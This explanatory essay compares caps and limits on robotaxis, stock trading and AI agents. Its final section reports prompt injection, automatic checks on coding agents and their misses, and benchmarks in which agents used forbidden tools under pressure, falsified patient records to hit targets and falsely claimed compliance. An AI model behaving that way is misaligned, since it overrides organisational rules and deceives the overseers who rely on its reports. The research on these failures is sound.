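Federal standards mainly cover a car's equipment, so they include no driving test for robotaxis. The administration is developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison expects the first standards for automated driving by the end of President Trump's term. For now, the agency relies mostly on investigations and recalls, which usually follow a failure on the road.

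### Two ways to sell rides without a steering wheel

Zoox and Tesla both build robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, but only Zoox has accepted the cap, and it did so reluctantly. In 2022 it certified that its vehicle met the existing standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Zoox agreed to seek an exemption after a standoff of about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

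Zoox applied for its exemption in August 2025. The exemption covers parts of eight safety standards and runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). A previous exemption for demonstrations barred Zoox from charging fares. Under the new one, it may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for paid rides but may not sell them to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where the vehicles operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

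The agency will also issue "Operational Authorizations" that may expand as the technology matures, according to NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. These could work much like California's staged permits, which allow more as the evidence improves. The drawback is that NHTSA will set the pace for one company at a time. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) objects that oversight built to "evolve as Zoox's technology advances" could favour the first company to get an exemption. Cyclists, road safety organisations and disability groups supported Zoox's application, while transport unions opposed it.

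Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using ordinary Model Ys with an employee in the passenger seat. In the San Francisco area, it had to keep a driver at the wheel because it lacked California's driverless permits. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no conventional controls. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard, so the company says it needs no exemption and faces no cap.

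NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit examines how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. Under one of those standards, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". The agency sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of October 30 but marked the whole response confidential, Rivers reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge its legal argument. Tesla could sensibly argue that a rule about how a driver brakes has no purpose in a car without a driver. But Zoox applied for an exemption from the same standard because its vehicle has no brake pedal, which makes that argument harder to sustain.

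### Who wants to raise or replace the cap

Manufacturers have long wanted Congress to raise the cap because a factory limited to 2,500 cars a year has trouble recovering its costs. A draft bill by Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, would raise the cap to 90,000 a year and let exemptions last five years, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Guthrie's Motor Vehicle Modernization Act includes "significant reforms" to the exemption process, according to a committee staff memo for the *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). The full committee approved an amended version 48–1 in May.

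The SELF DRIVE Act would go further by letting manufacturers leave out manual controls, so a car like Zoox's would not need an exemption for lacking them. In return, a manufacturer would have to maintain a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that its cars are safe. The evidence would have to cover school buses and emergency vehicles, among other things. An industry group that represents Waymo and carmakers pushed for the bill and unions resisted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

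A safety case would address the danger more directly than a cap does, because it concerns how the cars drive. But the bill would also override state laws on driverless cars. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that he had "grave concerns" about this broad use of federal power. The Cruise case supports his concern, since state permits slowed the company and a state agency took its cars off the road. The US Chamber of Commerce replies that 34 states now have their own laws, and that this patchwork hinders deployment. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), a subcommittee advanced the bill in February by 12 votes to 11, after Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two sponsors, withdrew her support.

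NHTSA may make the cap irrelevant before Congress acts. It is revising eight sets of rules, including those on brake pedals, wipers and mirrors. Once it finishes, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency cannot change the cap of 2,500, but it writes the standards that make an exemption necessary. It says it is changing the old requirements because they are barriers to innovation, and that they remain in force until the new ones are ready.

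Some cities would prefer a cap on all robotaxis, whatever their design. A revised bill in Washington, DC, would limit each operator to 200 vehicles, according to *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). Waymo's estimated fleet in San Francisco is six times as large, so this limit would restrict the company in a way the federal cap never has.

### Whether a cap costs lives

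If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a cap on their number leaves some trips to more dangerous drivers. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves, compared introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Introducing them early saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, because the cars kept improving in use. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades.

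The best evidence for this argument comes from Waymo. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo chose the method, but it publishes its data, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has also found that its cars crash less than human drivers, as Carrier Management noted.

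The evidence on deaths is weaker because human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two over Waymo's distance, given the US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's results are also weak evidence about other companies. In September 2023 Cruise announced that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. A few weeks later one of them dragged a pedestrian, which shows that cars with a low average crash rate can still have a rare but serious fault.

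By a rough calculation, the federal cap might lead to about 50 more deaths a year. Suppose one manufacturer could build 90,000 exempted cars in a year instead of 2,500, each car drove 60,000 miles a year, and the cars prevented 80% of the deaths that human drivers would cause over the same distance. The additional 87,500 cars would drive 5.25 billion miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 63 deaths over that distance, and the exempted cars about 13.

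That assumes each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If only half of the robotaxi miles replaced human driving, the saving would fall to about 19 lives, although human taxi drivers also drive without passengers some of the time. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* gives a much larger estimate, that driverless cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. That estimate depends on widespread use across the country, which would take far more than one manufacturer's exemption.

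The argument is strong against a permanent cap on cars with a good record, but much weaker against capping a new design that has driven few miles. A small fleet limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt while evidence accumulates. A cap that rose automatically with safe miles driven would keep most of this protection and lead to fewer deaths than a fixed cap, but the federal cap stays at 2,500 however well a company's cars perform.

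### Whether the cap was ever the real constraint

So far the numerical cap has hardly constrained anyone. Cruise and Waymo avoided it by using cars with steering wheels. When Zoox won its exemption, its fleet of 105 vehicles was about 4% of what it may now deploy in one year. Even the Cybercab was within the cap at launch, since NHTSA estimated that its audit covered about 1,000 vehicles.

The need for an exemption has mattered more than the number of cars it allows. GM and Cruise applied in February 2022 to deploy the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel. NHTSA had still not decided in July 2024, when GM shelved the vehicle, partly because of regulatory uncertainty. Zoox lost about two years to its dispute with the agency and almost another year to its application. These delays pushed companies towards driverless cars with conventional controls, but companies still put thousands of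 those on the road. The federal rule therefore limited the design of driverless cars much more than it limited their growth.

The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year could still seriously constrain Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of Cybercabs. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's certification before the agency finishes rewriting the standards, the company will have to apply for an exemption, add the missing controls or persuade Congress to act. If the new standards come first, the cap may stop mattering for robotaxis before any manufacturer reaches it.

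## Trading halts and risk limits for automated trading

Computers place most of the orders on American stock markets and can move prices faster than any person can react. Since 1988 the exchanges have shared rules that stop trading when prices fall too far. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders before passing them on. Trading halts are scope limits because they restrict when anyone may trade. They bind every exchange and trading firm at once, so a firm doesn't lose customers to rivals by obeying them.

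### How the limits work

A market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. If it falls 7%, all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. If the fall reaches 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day, according to the SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*.

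Market-wide trading halts require no official's decision. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and several large trading firms, describes the steps. Each morning a shared data system calculates the three index levels, and from 9:30 a.m. it checks the index every second. When the index reaches a level, the system alerts the exchanges, which halt more than 9,000 stocks and funds and later reopen each one with an auction. The futures exchange CME still halts its index contracts manually, when its staff hear the news on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time.

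Price bands apply to single stocks. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that each band surrounds a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For a large company's stock above $3, the band is usually 5% either side, so if the reference price is $25, nobody may trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If sellers lower the lowest asking price to $23.75, trading pauses for five minutes unless buyers accept those offers or the sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds.

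The band moves with the price. If the stock's five-minute average slips gradually to $24.60, the band becomes $23.37 to $25.83. A stock that falls slowly can therefore lose a lot in a day without a pause. In 2025 the bands caused 10,763 pauses, about 43 per trading day. Stocks hit their bands nine times as often as they paused, because the orders usually cleared in time.

The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies before an order reaches an exchange. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary site, some brokers used to let customers send orders under the broker's identity without any checks, which traders called "naked" access. The rule banned this. Brokers must now have automatic controls that block orders that appear to be mistakes or exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The SEC requires brokers to manage these controls directly and exclusively.

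Checks take time, and some traders compete over tiny fractions of a second, so a broker that added checks when its competitors didn't would probably have lost those traders' business. The rule slows every broker, but each chooses its own thresholds, much as developers under California's SB 53 write their own safety frameworks.

### The crashes that set the numbers

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges introduced the first market-wide halts a year later and have changed the triggers several times since.

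| Adopted | Falls that stop trading | Length of the first halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | Up to 1 hour |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes |

The early triggers were set in points, so they became stricter as share prices rose. By January 1997, a 250-point fall was less than 4% of the Dow. Training compute thresholds have the opposite problem, since they become looser as algorithms improve.

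The first halts came on October 27, 1997. Trading stopped when the Dow was down 4.54%, resumed half an hour later, and soon stopped for the rest of the day with the index down about 7%. SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen by as much as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence that buyers had disappeared. The exchanges then switched to much higher triggers, set as percentages. This loosened the limit soon after its first use, but the reason was sound and the SEC had to approve the change.

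On May 6, 2010, the new triggers were too high. The Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some stocks briefly traded at one penny. The fall did not reach the 10% trigger, and even if it had, the rules did not allow a 10% halt after 2:30 p.m. A joint investigation by the SEC and the futures regulator found that one fund's software had been selling about $4.1 billion of index futures without regard to price or time.

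After the crash, the SEC approved the current triggers and extended the hours when they apply. It introduced trading pauses for single stocks, which price bands later replaced, and banned the placeholder quotes that had allowed trades at a penny. It also ordered the industry to build a shared record of orders and trades so that investigators could reconstruct such events.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

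A risk limit does little if the software cannot enforce it, as a failure at Knight Capital, a large broker, showed in 2012. Knight had left an unused function in the program that routed its orders, and a 2005 code change had broken it. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on August 1, some orders triggered the broken function, which did not register when an order had been filled and so kept sending more.

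The SEC (2013) found that Knight's program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. By the time the program stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost more than $460 million. A market-wide halt could not have helped, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, and the index barely moved.

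The market access rule was already in force. Knight had set capital thresholds, but its controls could not stop orders that exceeded them. The account that received the unwanted shares was not linked to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

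Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss. The loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers, since it had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013)). The SEC responded mainly by enforcing and explaining the existing rule. Knight was its first case under the rule, and in April 2014 its staff answered 19 common questions about what brokers had to do (National Law Review's *SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission) Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5* (2014)). Compliance is still imperfect. FINRA, which supervises brokers, lists firms' failure to set pre-trade order limits among its examiners' findings in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*.

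### August 2015 and March 2020

The price bands caused problems of their own on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough for a market-wide halt, but the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single stock. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they could not do this reliably while some of those shares were paused or had not yet opened. Some funds fell much further than their holdings.

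The exchanges then changed how they calculate a stock's first reference price of the day and how they reopen stocks after a pause. They also removed the double-width bands that had applied to some stocks at the opening. The new reopening auctions seem to have helped. In March 2020, two exchanges extended a fund's reopening auction if the auction price would have fallen outside set limits, while Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without these extensions were more likely to pause again soon after reopening. Nasdaq has since adopted them.

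The market-wide halts faced their hardest test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and trading stopped each time. On March 16 the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the index's stocks had completed their opening auctions. The rule held because nobody relaxed it between halts, even though investors who urgently wanted to sell had to wait.

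The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. All the stocks in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and price swings soon returned to the levels of the surrounding weeks. But the exchanges and trading firms were judging their own system, and they had no comparable market without halts to show whether prices would have settled anyway.

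The revisions afterwards were small. CME widened its overnight limit on index futures from 5% to 7%, to match the first trigger for stocks. It also began reopening futures five minutes before stocks, to give traders some idea of the right price. The 7, 13 and 20% triggers had officially been a pilot since 2012, and in 2022 the SEC made them permanent.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

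The main objection to halts is that they may cause the panic they are supposed to prevent. If traders expect the market to close, they may hurry to sell while they can, which pushes prices towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. With the breaker, prices swung much more sharply as they approached the trigger, which made a halt more likely, and trading increased. The researchers' data supported these predictions. In the model, halts can make investors better or worse off overall. They are more useful when traders speculate irrationally and more harmful when investors need to trade to share risks. Chen also questioned the March 2020 halts, asking MIT Sloan, "Was it necessary to pause the market so frequently" during a major fundamental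 shock?

WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found, however, that in March 2020 traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.07% on March 11 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on March 16 without reaching 13%. Two days are weak evidence, though, and a magnet effect could make a halt more likely without making it certain.

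In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when the market fell 5% and a closure for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The triggers were so close together that traders who sold after the halt could quickly cause the closure. The market closed early on January 4 and 7, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and contributed to volatility. An automatic trigger that binds everyone can therefore still fail when first used if its thresholds are badly chosen. The American exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997, when their two triggers were also close together.

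A US advisory subcommittee cited China's experience in 2016 when it suggested raising the first trigger for a trading halt back to 10%, but the exchanges kept it at 7%. That was probably the right choice. The S&P 500 fell 7% within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, so a halt at that level would rarely occur and would have few chances to do harm.

### Trading through the night

The current commercial pressure comes from investors who want to trade at any hour, but the regular price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Brokers such as Robinhood and Charles Schwab offered overnight trading before the exchanges did (Randall, *Round-the-clock trading is coming, but retail investors are already there*, 2026). Private venues called alternative trading systems had been open at night for about three years, a New York Stock Exchange executive said in *NYSE plans overnight stock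 trading with 20% price limits* (EconoTimes, 2026).

On December 6, 2026, five exchanges, including Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, added overnight trading (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week*, 2026). One of them, 24X, had asked the SEC for permission to start overnight trading before the industry's shared price feeds were ready for it.

The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) created temporary price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. For most stocks, the band is based on the closing price and the last trade before 7:45 p.m., and runs from 20% below the lower of the two to 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $25 and its last trade before 7:45 p.m. is at $22, its overnight band is $17.60 to $30.

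The SEC responded to competition by applying the limit to the competitors too. Every venue that trades these stocks overnight, including the private ones, must now have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands. But the overnight limit is much weaker than the daytime one. The bands are at least four times as wide for a large company's stock, and reaching one does not automatically pause trading, though the exchange that lists the stock may halt it for the rest of the night. The amendment also adds no overnight version of the market-wide halt.

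The exchanges chose a 20% limit because the private venues already used it, so the SEC mostly made an existing practice compulsory. Few people trade at night, and a narrow band could stop prices from reflecting genuine news. *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reports that participants at an SEC roundtable worried that even limited restrictions could leave stocks at unrealistic values. The exchanges will collect data on overnight trading and then propose permanent rules. Those rules will show whether the SEC tightens the limit once overnight trading has become a valuable business.

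### Why these limits last, and what frontier AI lacks

An automatic trigger takes the decision away from people who would lose money by stopping. It works for stocks because everyone accepts the S&P 500 as a measure, and a computer can check it every second. Frontier AI has no such measure of danger, because capability tests need interpretation and training compute is only a rough proxy. Narrower triggers are possible, such as the automatic stop in OpenAI's Control Room.

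A market-wide halt also keeps trading firms from gaining a lead over one another, whereas no law yet requires rival AI developers to stop at the same time. The overnight bands suggest that a regulator can extend a limit to competing venues that it did not cover, but the SEC already had legal authority over those venues.

Trading halts cause little disruption because they are short. A fifteen-minute halt takes up less than 4% of the trading day, and trading resumes whether or not anyone has fixed the cause of the fall. A halt is often enough, since buyers may return once they have had time to think. But a pause in AI training might last months, and misalignment does not go away by itself while developers wait. The proposed waiting periods for AI do at least have a fixed end date, as trading halts do.

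The SEC was able to reconstruct Knight's failure from detailed records and penalise the firm. Regulators of frontier AI still depend largely on what developers report, though a law could let embedded evaluators keep records that developers cannot alter.

Exchanges have also had decades to practise. They test the market-wide halts four times a year, and real crashes have exposed triggers that were too low, too high or inactive at times of day when they were needed. The market recovered from each of those mistakes, so regulators could correct the rule, but they may not get that chance with the most dangerous AI systems.

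## Approval rules and task limits for AI agents

A company can limit an AI agent in three ways. It can write an instruction into the text that the agent reads before starting work, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. It can make the agent show a person a permission prompt and wait for approval before each action, which works only if the person reads the prompt. Or it can use software to restrict which tools and data the agent can reach, though the restriction must cover every way the agent could cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

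An instruction is tested most severely when the agent can't finish its task without breaking it. Permission prompts are tested less severely but many times a day, because each one interrupts somebody's work.

### Instructions and restrictions in one office

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. Suppose an office uses it to answer customers and wants to keep their records private.

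The office could instruct the agent never to share the records with outsiders. The instruction covers all three tools, and a capable model can apply it to situations that nobody foresaw. But nothing prevents the model from breaking it. The model might misinterpret the instruction or prioritize finishing the job over following it. It might also follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

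In McCann's example, the office relies on software that checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The software works whether or not the model is trying to follow the rules. But it doesn't check the browser, so the records could leak that way even if the email filter worked as designed. Knight Capital had a similar gap in 2012, when its automatic controls did not cover the account that received the unwanted shares.

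McCann would send every action that affects the outside world through a single checkpoint. The argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, which proves that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No checker can therefore always be right about whether the code an agent writes will obey a policy. A checkpoint's task is easier because it only has to determine whether the agent has permission for the action it has requested. The theorem still allows for useful checkers that are sometimes wrong, and McCann, who works for a software vendor, accepts that several imperfect checks together can be safe enough for many purposes.

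A checkpoint may still let through an action that is permitted but wrong. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested an AI assistant on 25 tasks in a business application. The assistant completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe with all its restrictions on, but completed only 17 with some of them off, partly because it no longer received the detailed error messages that had helped it correct its mistakes. The less restricted version also changed the wrong record twice. The application's own checks allowed this because the user had permission to make such changes and the requests were in the correct form. The full version could have caught these mistakes by asking the user to confirm which record to change. The test was small, and Sohail and Haider were evaluating their own design.

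| Limit | Example in the office | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "Do not share customer records" | The model reads the instruction but does not follow it |
| Permission prompt | An employee approves each email | The employee approves without reading |
| Technical restriction | Software blocks emails that contain customer data | The data leaves through a tool that the software does not check |

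The office can't remove the agent's access to records completely, because the agent needs them to answer customers. It could restrict the agent to the record of the customer who wrote in, and instruct it on what to put in the reply.

### How people use permission prompts

Most of the evidence on permission prompts comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

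Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. They seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the work generally. This can work well for mistakes they can undo, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

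Anthropic interpreted these figures as a sign that users' trust grew gradually. But it acknowledged, in a text reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have been changing a setting to suit their preferences, since Claude Code required manual approval by default. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) offers another explanation, that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

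Later figures suggest that fatigue matters a good deal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but a plan is also easier to judge because it explains what the agent is trying to do, while a prompt often shows only a line of code.

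*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

Even careful developers may pay little attention to approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were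 more likely to approve actions without close review, though the survey does not establish why.

Wu and colleagues planned to ask about autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five user roles, which run from operator to observer. People who tried a draft of the survey found the roles hard to interpret, so the final version used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. The answers varied much more between developers than between kinds of task. Two people in the same firm may therefore give an agent very different amounts of freedom for the same job, unless the firm sets the level for them.

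A single autonomy scale can also hide some of an agent's influence. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) measures autonomy separately for reasoning, selecting options and acting. An agent that needs approval for every action can still steer its user by leaving out good options.

### Why automatic checks replaced prompts

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a trade-off in designing approval prompts. Frequent requests tire people out, while broad permissions let more actions through unseen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that permissions granted in advance may also not fit a later situation. By June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these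 rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company added auto mode to two existing options. Users could already run the agent in an isolated environment, which was safe but needed new configuration for each added capability, or switch off approval prompts, which took no effort but gave no protection. In auto mode, a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decisions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to prompting the user for approval.

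Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. It had first run a trial with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so adding their review to the automatic check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

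These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the gap is so large that careful users would have to be many times better than the testers to match the check. Staff who provide the human oversight that EU law requires for high-risk systems could also become less attentive if they had to approve hundreds of actions a day.

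The check does worse on less obvious cases. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions Anthropic tested in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

An automatic check helps most when the model itself is less reliable. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09% without it. OpenAI's similar check made a larger difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

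Auto mode relaxes an autonomy limit by letting the agent do more without a person's approval. According to Anthropic's evidence, it also blocks more dangerous actions than the old limit did, because many users had stopped enforcing the old one. However, users lose a regular reason to look at what the agent is doing.

### What models do when a rule blocks the goal

Researchers have tested whether agents follow written instructions by giving them simulated jobs in which a rule blocks their goal. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same task. The researchers told the agent what harm the forbidden tool would cause, and made the safe tool fail every time. They then sent up to 12 messages that increased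 the pressure on the agent, such as a closer deadline or heavier financial losses.

Across 12 models, the share of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2% to 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7% to 77.8%. A low rate without pressure therefore did not reliably predict a low rate under pressure. When the researchers asked directly, the models almost always acknowledged that the tool was forbidden. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

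Pressure may not explain the whole increase. Each round of messages also gave the agent more chances to choose the forbidden tool and more experience of the safe one failing. Some agents might have used the forbidden tool after enough failures even if nobody had mentioned a deadline. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) test agents whose performance targets conflict with ethical, legal and safety rules. They published the benchmark in December 2025 and later added 2026 models. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 qualify. One model falsified the records of 25 ineligible people to reach the target.

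The rate of serious violations ranged from none in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8%. Newer models were not reliably better. The rates for the earlier GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 were lower, at 6.3% and 40%. When the researchers asked a model that had broken a rule to review the run, it judged its own conduct unethical in most cases. Grok 4.20 did so in 46 of 49.

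Every scenario came in two versions. One ordered the agent to reach the target, while the other only made clear that a good result depended on reaching it. The average violation rates were similar, at about 33% and 29% respectively. The benchmark has no version without a target, so it cannot measure how much the targets contributed to the violations.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Unfinished-Bench* (November 2026). They created seven fictional organisations with staff directories, internal documents and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could not fully complete its task without breaking a rule. In one, a payment needs two signatures but has only one. The rule appeared either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. In half of the runs, the agent was also told to keep going until the work was complete, and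 received up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early.

| Experiment | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues, forbidden tool with a harmful-sounding name | 18.6% | 46.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, same rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Li and colleagues, performance target | Not tested | About 29% to 33% |

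The location of a rule affected whether agents followed it more than pressure to finish the task did. Agents rarely broke a rule in a document because they had missed it. Under pressure, 98.3% of these violations came after the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen. The agents seem to have given the user's request more weight than the organisation's rules, even though the user had no authority to waive them. A policy in an office's staff handbook is therefore a much weaker limit on an agent than the same sentence in the agent's instructions.

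Lee and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models and found very large differences. When the rule was in a document and the agent was pressed to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. An AI judge examined 178 violations that occurred only under pressure and found that in 60 of them the agent's final report falsely claimed that it had complied, so a manager who relied on such reports would miss many violations.

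### What simulated tasks can show

The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which the agent could not fully reach its goal within the rules, so a violation rate of 30% in these experiments does not mean that agents break rules in 30% of real work. If an office gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month and the goal conflicts with the rules in one task in a thousand, an agent that breaks the rules in 30% of conflicts would do so about three times a month. Nobody has measured how often these conflicts arise in ordinary offices, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

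The simulated workplaces also leave out things that might prevent a violation. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, everyone who could approve an exception was away, and the agent could not contact them. An employee in the same position might wait for one of them to return. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use.

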